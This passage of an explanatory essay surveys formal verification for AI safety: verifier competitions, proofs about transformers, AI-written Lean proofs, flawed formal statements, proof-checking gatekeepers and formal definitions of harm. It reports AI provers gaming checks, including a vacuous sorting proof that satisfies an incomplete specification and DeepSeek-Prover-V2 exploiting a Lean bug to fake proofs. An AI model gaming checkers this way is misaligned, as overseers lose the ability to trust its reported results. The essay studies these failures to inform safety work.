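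At 2/255, a wider network scored slightly higher on ordinary pictures, at 85.4 per cent, but lower on proofs, at 60.3 per cent. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier ran out of time on 14 per cent of the wider network's pictures, against 7 per cent for the narrower one. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the benchmark's proposer that verification is becoming a bottleneck, since a better-trained network is of limited use if nobody can finish the proof.

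Christiano had in mind an "easy" property, one that the network satisfies with room to spare, so these figures don't refute him. Many pictures lie close to the border between two classes, which leaves a classifier little room. But nobody has shown that avoiding catastrophe is easy in this sense for a language model.

### The state of the art in 2026

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at American universities, won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won in 2025. A new tool, Vibecheck, came a close second in 2026, settling 3,108 problems. A team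 at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, so AI is already making verification tools quicker to write.

The winner's results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
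| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft benchmark shows how much the tools have improved. When Katz and colleagues introduced its properties in 2017, a single check could take days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

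The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and the winner proved every property tested on it. But some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, which keeps the ranges narrow throughout the network. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved. This comparison is a little unfair because the proposers had removed the easiest pictures from the transformer problems. Transformers are harder to verify partly because they multiply uncertain quantities by each other, whereas a ReLU network mostly multiplies them by fixed numbers.

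Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. That would be remarkable if the proofs were correct, but ACT also got ten penalties on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark contains few, if any, problems with a known counterexample, so false proofs are hard to detect there.

False proofs are a concern. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Some of these failures came from trivial bugs, but a safety case needs a verifier that other people can check. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs.

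Some of the limits are engineering problems. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard verification software has to fit a network's weights and bounds into the memory of a single graphics processor (GPU). They adapt techniques that developers already use to train large models on many GPUs. This should let the software handle bigger networks, but it won't tighten loose bounds.

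### Proofs about transformers

One way to get tighter bounds is to work out how the network operates and use that in the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,000 parameters. Each transformer's task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

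With so few inputs, a brute-force proof is possible. Running the network on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) sequences confirms an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. To reduce the computation, the researchers worked out the network's method, which is to attend far more to larger numbers and then copy whatever it attended to. A proof that used part of this explanation had to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It took about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and still guaranteed 95 per cent accuracy. A proof that used more of the explanation took $2^{21}$ operations but guaranteed only 70 per cent.

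The guarantee weakens because the explanation does not exactly match the network. Real weights contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that, as in the two-neuron problem, these worst cases can grow quickly from one component to the next even when the actual noise is small. They considered this a key obstacle for models with many layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later presented compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

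*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify how the first layer of GPT-2 directs attention when the inputs shift slightly. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 that is small by today's standards, and its smallest version has 124 million parameters. At one small shift, plain intervals certified 8.5 per cent of the cases, and CROWN, the family of bounds behind the competition's winner, certified 0.2 per cent. The paper's own method, which is related to the zonotope, certified 85.4 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret because a sound certificate should never cover a case that an attack can break, yet the paper's attacks and random tests found only 44.8 per cent of the cases to be stable.

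In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed a model of GPT-2's size to prove something about how it closes a quotation with the correct mark, single or double. Somani first trained a variant with simpler arithmetic, then replaced some of its attention components with short programs, and finally isolated a path of three connections that performed the task. The proof covers 1,280 listed prompts and took 67 seconds.

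Running the path on all 1,280 prompts would have established most of what the proof establishes about them. The proof also shows that the answer doesn't change under any small disturbance to the numbers just before the output, which no finite number of runs could show. A nearly identical task, with brackets in place of quotation marks, didn't reduce to a small path. Getting every answer right took all 144 of the model's attention components. Somani concluded that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify".

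Prompts vary widely in length, which is a further obstacle. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) looks for certificates that hold at every length, for a class of language models that process text with a running memory. Neither intervals nor the zonotopes tested in the paper produced such a certificate for models whose memory is controlled by learned gates. Whether another method could do so remains open. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead approximates a transformer with a simpler machine that is easier to analyse, but its guarantees apply only to a restricted type of transformer.

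### Certificates for models with billions of parameters

Researchers have now proved bounds for much larger models, but on much narrower questions. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes one prompt and bounds the probability that the model's response has a given property.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose, for example, that it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.6 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.3. The true probability of an acceptable response must then lie between 0.6 and 0.7, because the remaining 0.1 is unexplored. BEAVER can stop at any time, and its bounds will be valid.

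Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They tested for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language, and capped the responses at 16 or 32 tokens. They called a prompt "safe" if the probability of an acceptable response was provably at least 90 per cent, and "risky" if it was provably less. They tested the largest model, Llama 3.3, on 300 prompts designed to elicit insecure code. Of these, 155 were risky, 25 were safe, and 120 remained undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

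These proofs are about a model with 70 billion parameters, so Hatfield-Dodds's remark about size was too sweeping. But BEAVER avoids the hard part of the problem, which is reasoning about prompts that nobody has tried. It runs the network on a given prompt and adds up the results, much as an engineer could test a heater's controller on all 65,536 temperature readings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 tokens, too many to run one by one. The number of likely responses also grows very quickly with length, so BEAVER can't yet handle a whole page of text.

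For claims about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues resort to statistics. They drew 300 prompts at random from a large set of attempts to extract email addresses, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the whole set was risky for every model. This is useful to a developer, but it applies only to that set, and an attacker can write prompts outside it.

The tool is better at exposing danger than at ruling it out, but exposing danger is still useful. In tests for toxic language, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as random sampling did on the same budget. It also showed that two models that reason in writing before answering don't always follow their reasoning. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, the final answer was still provably risky 22 per cent of the time for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

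### Rounding errors and unpredictable chips

The second part of Hatfield-Dodds's point about rounding concerns hardware. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Since rounding depends on the order, the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input. In 2024 he offered to bet that one project proposed by advocates would produce no useful bounds, because such chips and their various number formats are hard to model.

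Omohundro replied that a proof needs only a range guaranteed to contain the result, whatever the order of operations, so it doesn't have to simulate the chip. The number formats have exact definitions, and where a chip's manual specifies a function only up to the last digit, the range can allow for the error.

He is right about this, and the bound for a sum is simple. If each addition introduces a relative error of at most *u*, then adding *n* numbers in any order gives an error of at most

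$$(n-1)\,u\,(|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|)$$

Take 4,096 numbers. In a common 32-bit format, *u* is $2^{-24}$, and the error is at most 0.024 per cent of the total size of the numbers. In a common 16-bit format, *u* is $2^{-11}$, and the bound is twice the total size, which is useless. (Chips often multiply in a short format and add in a longer one, so the first figure is usually closer to the truth for a single sum.)

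Another participant in the discussion raised the stronger objection. They argued that for a real system, such as a Llama model with 405 billion parameters running in an 8-bit format, the ranges would widen through the layers until they were too wide to be useful. Keeping them narrow would require assuming that the rounding errors are effectively random and that no adversary controls them, which is reasonable but means the result is no longer a worst-case proof. The same participant noted that ranges already become extremely wide on tiny models for reasons unrelated to rounding. Rounding therefore adds to the looseness but isn't its main cause, and modelling the chip perfectly wouldn't remove it. Omohundro prefers to check the network's outputs instead.

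Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, although PyRAT, one tool in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one system and not on another. Somani proves properties of the exact arithmetic and separately tests whether the running program matches it.

### What the proven properties are about

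Most of the image problems in the competition ask for the same thing. Take a picture $x_0$ with the correct label *c*, and let $s_j(x)$ be the network's score for label *j*. The property is that

$$s_c(x) > s_j(x) \quad \text{for every other label } j$$

for every picture *x* that differs from $x_0$ by at most ε in each colour value. This is easy to state because it says nothing about what a sloth is. A person supplied the label for this one picture, and the proof covers only its close neighbours. The next photograph of a sloth needs a label and a proof of its own.

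For the aircraft networks, by contrast, five numbers describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can say for whole regions of those numbers which advice would be wrong. In other benchmarks, the property to be proved is that a controller keeps a small simulated system stable, or that predicted power flows stay within a grid's limits. These are recognisably safety properties, but they all concern systems whose situation can be described by a short list of measurements.

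The benchmark in the competition that comes closest to testing for deception or harm is safeNLP, which uses one set of users' questions about whether they are talking to a machine and another of medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The benchmark's proposers generated paraphrases of each sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether every point in the box gets the same, correct label. The winning tool settled all 1,080 problems and found that in 662 of them some point in the box gets the wrong label. For the rest, a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

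## What do the labs' uses of formal proof in mathematics and code show?

The leading labs publish little about proving properties of large networks, but they now use large networks to write proofs. A proof about prime numbers or a sorting program contains nothing about the network that wrote it, so the network's size doesn't affect whether anyone can check the proof. Someone who trusts such proofs but doubts proofs of safety must doubt something other than proof itself.

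### An untrusted author and a small checker

Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, while a checker reads only one candidate. The checker for MetaMath, a long-established system for formal proofs, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. A person can read those 300 lines and leave the search to an AI they don't trust.

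Lean has a similar core, a small program called the kernel. The kernel rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, regardless of whether the AI reasoned well, guessed or meant to deceive. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and run it through an independent checker.

According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give the start-up Axiom's model a problem in ordinary language, the model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate program checks every step. But the untrusted model also writes the formal statement, and the checker can't verify that this statement matches what the researchers meant.

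A short piece of Lean shows why this matters. Suppose someone asks an AI for a function that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that the output is in order. The AI returns this:

```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (fun a b => a ≤ b) (mySort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a number that comes after it. This is true of an empty list because it has no numbers, and the last line cites this fact from the library. The proof is valid, and the kernel accepts it.

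The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Requiring the same length wouldn't be enough, since a list of zeros would then pass. The usual fix is to add `List.Perm (mySort xs) xs`, which states that the output is a rearrangement of the input. Together, the two requirements leave exactly one correct output for each input, but they don't limit how long the program takes to produce it.

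*Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper about such failures in code that language models write, describes automatic checks for programs with no stated result, for results that are trivially true, and for commands that switch the proof off. A language model also reviews the code for other kinds of cheating.

### From olympiad problems to open conjectures

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, writes proofs in Lean. During training, it received a reward when Lean accepted a proof. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and, with a second system for geometry, reached a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof did not have to interpret the original wording.

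Networks can also do good mathematics without formal proof. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, which is gold-medal level. The model wrote in ordinary language and people had to grade its answers, which they can do for six olympiad problems but not for hundreds of research papers.

By August 2026, OpenAI had moved on to research problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each solution came with a Lean certificate. In October the company released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort per result at about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked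 in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on its construction. None of the three had come with Lean code. The withdrawals are only weak evidence that Lean-checked papers are more reliable, because all three go back to a single error, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so the error could easily have occurred in one of those by chance. The better argument for the checker is that Lean would have rejected any proof of the faulty step.

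Axiom's system works on open problems too. In some cases it has produced a complete, machine-checked proof on its own in about 24 hours, Axios reported, citing Ken Ono, the company's founding mathematician.

Checking sometimes takes much more computing power than the 300 lines of Python might suggest. Anthropic used AI to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. It asked the Xena blogger to look at the result, but the blogger ran out of memory trying to compile it and declined to make any claims until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

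### Programs that come with proofs

Verified code has a longer history, and AI has recently made it much easier to write. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, on 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies programs in the widely used language Rust, and on 27 per cent in Lean. The paper attributes the low Lean score mostly to models having trained more on mathematical theorems than on code.

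Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who worked on that benchmark, compares it with the easier task of proving an existing program correct. In *Provably Safe AI*, he reports that success on the easier task rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

These are fairly small programs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) used proofs from real systems software, including the operating system Atmosphere. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 93 per cent of the Atmosphere tasks, and it can't have memorised the answers because the code wasn't public before its training ended. However, human experts had already split the proofs into lemmas, the intermediate steps of a long argument. Without these lemmas, even the best models failed far more often or needed much more time and money. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), which tested models on the same classical algorithms in all three languages, Dafny was again the easiest. The strongest models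 could repair a complex proof by reasoning for longer, while open models soon stopped improving.

All of these tests used models that are now out of date, so today's models would probably score higher. Every test also supplied the specification, so none measured whether a model could find out what a user wanted.

There is much less public evidence that the labs verify their own software. Boris Cherny's experiment with one of Anthropic's packages is the clearest example. Anthropic's larger project dealt with other people's code, in 123 open-source libraries.

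### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

In mathematics, at least, researchers have started to measure how often a formal statement fails to match the theorem it is meant to express. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal. They reviewed every statement in depth, but a later audit by AI models found mistakes in the files for 11 of the 50 papers. For another seven, the audit showed that the published theorem itself left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it.

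So experts who took great care got about one statement in five wrong on the first attempt. FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems that Google DeepMind maintains, holds 3,604 statements and has had 511 corrections of this type. (That isn't quite an error rate, since one correction may cover several statements, or a statement may need several.)

AI translators do worse, or at least the models in *Magenta* (2026) did. A model translated 30 problems from an American high-school competition into Lean, many times each. About 67 per cent of the translations were valid Lean. A second model compared those with the original problems and rejected 67 per cent of them as unfaithful, which left 22 per cent of the total. The second model no doubt made some mistakes too, but the gap between 67 and 22 per cent is too large for them to explain all of it.

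A formal statement can be wrong in many ways. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists Lean files that compiled although they were empty, defined the central concept as "true", or stated only one half of an equivalence. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five well-known test sets and their copies. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Because the copies overlap, these numbers don't give an error rate. In one combinatorics problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. Other problems were wrong because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. One of the five test sets was miniF2F, on which leading systems now score above 90 per cent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with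 Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

The OpenAI release had a milder form of the problem. For around 38 of its 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Whether a misstatement does any damage depends on its direction. The Xena post gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

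$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \geq 3$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failed attempts will eventually reveal the mistake. The same reasoning can even support a statement that nobody has read. Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post says its writer had met no one who claimed to have checked them carefully, and it calls the proof's existence by far the best evidence that they are right.

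That evidence helps catch mistakes that make a theorem false, but not omissions. If a condition is missing from what the AI has to prove, as in the sorting example, the proof gets easier. A safety specification that leaves out a hazard has the same defect. The proof will go through, and nothing in the process will show that the hazard is missing.

An AI trained to get proofs accepted may also find such gaps faster than people. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three "proofs" by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a bug that made Lean report success when there was no proof. They expect systems trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Lean's kernel itself has had bugs. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of an OpenAI model in July 2026, according to the notes for version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026). Within a week, version 4.32.2 of Lean (2026)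 fixed another, which a malicious program could have used to get any statement accepted. Independent checkers reduce this risk because an attacker has to fool all of them.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up does not correspond to its written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Like the NP-completeness of network verification, this result is about the worst case, and mathematicians routinely resolve ambiguities in particular texts. If the Lean statement is faithful to the theorem, the Lean proof still establishes it despite such a mismatch, but the mismatch matters a great deal to someone who wants to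 learn from the written argument.

The Annals project's most telling result for proofs of safety may be that formally stating a theorem now often takes longer than proving it, even in pure mathematics, where the terms are already defined on paper. Browning and colleagues spent ten months stating 50 theorems. They published them on a public leaderboard on 17 August 2026, and by 2 October AI systems had supplied accepted proofs of 40. This comparison makes the provers look a little better than they are, because the team had mostly picked results that were easy to state, and submitters could work from the published proofs. But of the 207 papers the team considered, it rated 74 in the two hardest categories for stating the result formally, because Lean's library lacks so many of the definitions.

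### From theorems to actions

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the pattern from theorems to actions in the world. In their proposal, an AI system that wants to run a program, start a machine or synthesise a molecule must first supply a proof that the action meets a formal safety specification. A gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The idea builds on proof-carrying code, introduced by George Necula in the 1990s, in which a program from an untrusted source comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

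A little notation shows how this avoids the proof problem for networks. Let *S*(*x*, *y*) mean that action *y* is safe in situation *x*, according to the specification and the world model. To verify a network *N* directly, an engineer has to prove

$$S(x, N(x)) \quad \text{for every } x$$

which is a claim about everything the network might ever do. With a gatekeeper, the network instead proposes an action *y* and a proof *p* for the situation at hand. The engineer also chooses a default action *d*(*x*), such as switching off, and proves once that it is always safe. The gatekeeper then does the following:

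$$G(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } p \text{ is a valid proof of } S(x, y) \\ d(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*S*(*x*, *G*(*x*)) holds for every *x*. If *p* is valid, it proves that *y* is safe, and otherwise the default is safe. This argument does not depend on how the network works, so it holds for a network of any size, including one that is trying to cause harm.

In the heater example, *S* means that the room will still be at 49 degrees or less after the next step. At 46 degrees, the network can propose heating and prove that 46 + 2 is at most 49. At 48 degrees, no such proof exists because 48 + 2 is 50, so the gatekeeper leaves the heater off. The gatekeeper could do the sum itself for a rule this simple. Proofs become useful when it is hard to work out that an action is safe but easy to check the reasoning, as might be true of a plan for running a power grid.

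A gatekeeper can be perfectly safe but useless, since a network that never finds a proof would leave the house cold all winter. Some systems also have no simple default. A plane, for example, can't switch off in mid-air. For physical systems, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to go further than putting a checker in front of one machine. They imagine hardware that won't run any program without a proof, and they expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks. In his talk, Tegmark proposes using networks to discover algorithms and then having AI turn what the networks have learned into verified code. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket, people would ask him to write it down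 as code instead of sending him up to steer. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to extract a larger share of their knowledge this way. He may be right, but the talk supports this only with an analogy, that people, unlike cats, can write down some of what they know. It is also unclear what verified code for giving tactful advice would look like.

The gatekeeper leaves *S* for people to supply, and Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing specifications, with help from AI. They think it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But in the same paper they also want AI to design only molecules that are provably safe for humans, which nobody knows how to state formally. When Hatfield-Dodds criticised the idea of a provably safe DNA synthesiser, Omohundro replied that they meant something simpler, a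 list of permitted sequences that a biosafety board might draw up. The board would then have to judge what is harmful, and the proof would cover only whether the machine keeps to the list.

### What the proofs would cost

Hatfield-Dodds worries that verified tools would lose to less verifiable rivals. That worry applies to any rule that demands a proof for every risky use, and the history of formal verification supports it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves write that building and verifying seL4 took "gargantuan effort". The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that even proofs of single theorems, such as the one in Peter Scholze's liquid tensor experiment, took teams of volunteers to formalise.

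The advocates reply that AI will do the work, and results in mathematics and code have made this reply much stronger since 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then turn to the chips that run advanced AI. They compare their plan to the approval of new medicines, where every company has to meet the same standard and so has a reason to invest in meeting it.

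Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to write the specification and check it for omissions, and the Annals project suggests that this is slow even for experts with excellent AI tools. A gatekeeper also blocks any useful action that nobody can prove safe, even if it is safe. A strict proof requirement would amount to a ban on assistants that answer questions in ordinary language, because there is no agreed statement to prove. Tegmark accepts something close to this consequence. He argues that people can cure cancer and travel to the stars with controllable tools if they take their time. But a country that takes its time needs the others to do the same, so his argument depends on international agreement.

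### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has tested this by backing a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, ran the programme at first, and Nora Ammann later took over. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as running energy systems, under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

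ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop AI that could use the programme's modelling and proof tools, but it dropped that branch of the programme in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every new frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to pay for would probably now arrive "by default". He had already thought he would, more likely than not, turn down every applicant. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the work to the tools.

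ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and moved the main focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple gave two reasons for preferring software: the programme needed results sooner because AI might change society earlier than he had assumed, and feedback comes faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that would let people oversee AI systems as they carry out long research tasks. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between infrastructure such as power stations and water systems.

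ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to the public than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense while it was still possible that developers would not make high-risk models openly available, but ARIA concluded that progress had ruled this out.

In her programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds the political reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so the programme would try to make society more resilient. She starts with cybersecurity because the need is urgent and earlier work shows promise. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components such as seL4 had withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. She acknowledges that proof effort has "historically scaled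 poorly with system size", but expects AI to change that.

Ammann also expects the difficulty to shift as AI takes over the proving. She writes in her thesis that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding ways for people to write and inspect specifications, such as software that searches for surprising cases a draft allows. Another part of the programme deals with how a society should choose acceptable levels of risk when the people affected disagree.

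Dalrymple and Ammann attribute this change to the pace of AI, the need for quick results and the lack of international agreement. Neither cites the difficulty of defining safety, though a firewall is far easier to specify than a safe assistant. Ammann still lists power grids, medical devices and clinical trials as later targets. The change does show that leading advocates no longer see the ability to find proofs as the main constraint and would rather spend their money on what goes into the proof, a position similar to that of the sceptics.

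### What explains the labs' choices

The labs use formal proof mostly for theorems and code, where someone can write down exactly what a correct answer is. One would expect this if the main obstacle to proving safety were specifying it. But a lab with no opinion about specifications might well do the same.

One use is training. Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of problems and a reliable way to mark the answers, and a proof checker can mark millions without human help. AlphaProof learned this way. Dalrymple told ARIA that the frontier companies are eager for hard new tasks of this kind. He added that a trusted kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. A company could value Lean for training without considering proofs of safety at all.

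The other reason is commercial. Customers pay for code with fewer security holes, and proving a famous theorem is good publicity. Anthropic's work on open-source libraries fits this explanation as well as it fits the one about specifications.

None of the uses described above involves a lab deciding whether to demand proofs from its own AI agents for a safety rule that is easy to state. A useful test would be a rule like "no change to the network settings may expose the customer database", because the settings are already formal but the consequences of a change can be hard to trace. A rule such as "write only inside this folder" is too simple, because ordinary file permissions enforce it without any proof. If labs began to require proofs for rules like the one about network settings, but kept using tests and monitors for anything that involves harm or deception, the specification would look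 much more like the real obstacle.

OpenAI's release of its manuscripts also suggests a simpler motive, speed. Most of the papers had no Lean code, and the writer of the Xena post had the impression that the company went ahead while some formalisations were still incomplete. So even in mathematics, a lab did not wait for the proofs to be checked. A wrong theorem about algebra harms nobody, and a company might be more patient where the stakes are higher. Still, the release fits a doubt about definitions less well than it fits DeepMind's worry that strong guarantees may not be ready in time.

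The labs' use of formal proof is evidence against the broadest form of the proof problem, the idea that nobody can get a trustworthy result from a network too large to understand. Anyone who accepts a Lean proof from such a network has accepted that this is possible. It is much weaker evidence about whether the definition problem or the world-model problem would defeat a proof about an assistant that gives medical advice, because pure mathematics largely avoids both. Mathematicians can agree on what a prime number is, and physical conditions don't affect whether a number is prime.

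## Can harm and deception be defined formally?

Philosophers have never agreed on what harm is. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. Still, two groups of researchers published mathematical definitions of harm in 2022, and a definition of deception followed in 2023. Each is precise enough for a verifier to use, but each needs inputs that somebody has to choose, and a different choice can change whether the same act counts as harmful or deceptive.

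### Harm as a comparison

On the most common philosophical account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. (Richens worked at DeepMind, so the interest in defining harm formally is not confined to the labs' critics.)

Suppose an agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and the outcome is *y*. Let $\bar a$ be a default action to compare it with, and let *U* measure how good each result is for the person affected. A causal model gives the probability that the default would have led to some outcome $y^*$ in this very case. The harm is then

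$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

This is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting cases where she would have been worse off as zero. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

Their main example is medical. Half of all patients recover from a disease without treatment. Treatment A saves 60 per cent of the others and hurts nobody. Treatment B kills the 20 per cent of patients who are allergic to it and cures the rest, however they would have fared untreated. Assume that the allergy is equally common among all kinds of patient. Then out of every 100 patients:

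- Under A, the 50 who would have recovered anyway survive, and so do 30 of the other 50.
- Under B, 80 survive. Of the 20 who die, 10 would have died untreated and 10 would have recovered.

Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so an AI that maximised survival would be indifferent between them. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, A benefits 30 patients and harms none, while B benefits 40 and harms 10. The net gain must be the same for both, in this case 30, because expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, as Richens and colleagues prove. A designer can make the AI prefer A by subtracting any positive multiple of the harm from the utility.

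Richens and colleagues applied the formula to a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent.

However, nobody can calculate this kind of harm from survival rates alone, because it depends on what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. If everyone allergic to B would have died anyway, B would harm nobody. If they would all otherwise have recovered, B would harm 20 patients in every 100. A trial would give the same survival rates in both cases, so the answer depends on the causal model, which may or may not be true.

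Richens and colleagues also prove that an AI can't reliably avoid harm by learning from outcomes alone. Their theorem covers any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, including a score learned from human feedback. For each such objective, under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the AI retrains after the change. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, but it gives a reason to want an explicit definition of harm, and it comes partly from researchers at an AI lab.

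### The choice of default

Suppose that A is the standard treatment, so that the natural question is how a patient would have done under A. Of the 20 patients who die under B, 16 would have survived under A. B now harms 16 patients in 100 where it harmed 10 before, and a doctor who treats nobody harms 30. If B is the standard treatment, A is the harmful one:

| Default | Harmed by A | Harmed by B | Harmed by no treatment |
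|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 40 |

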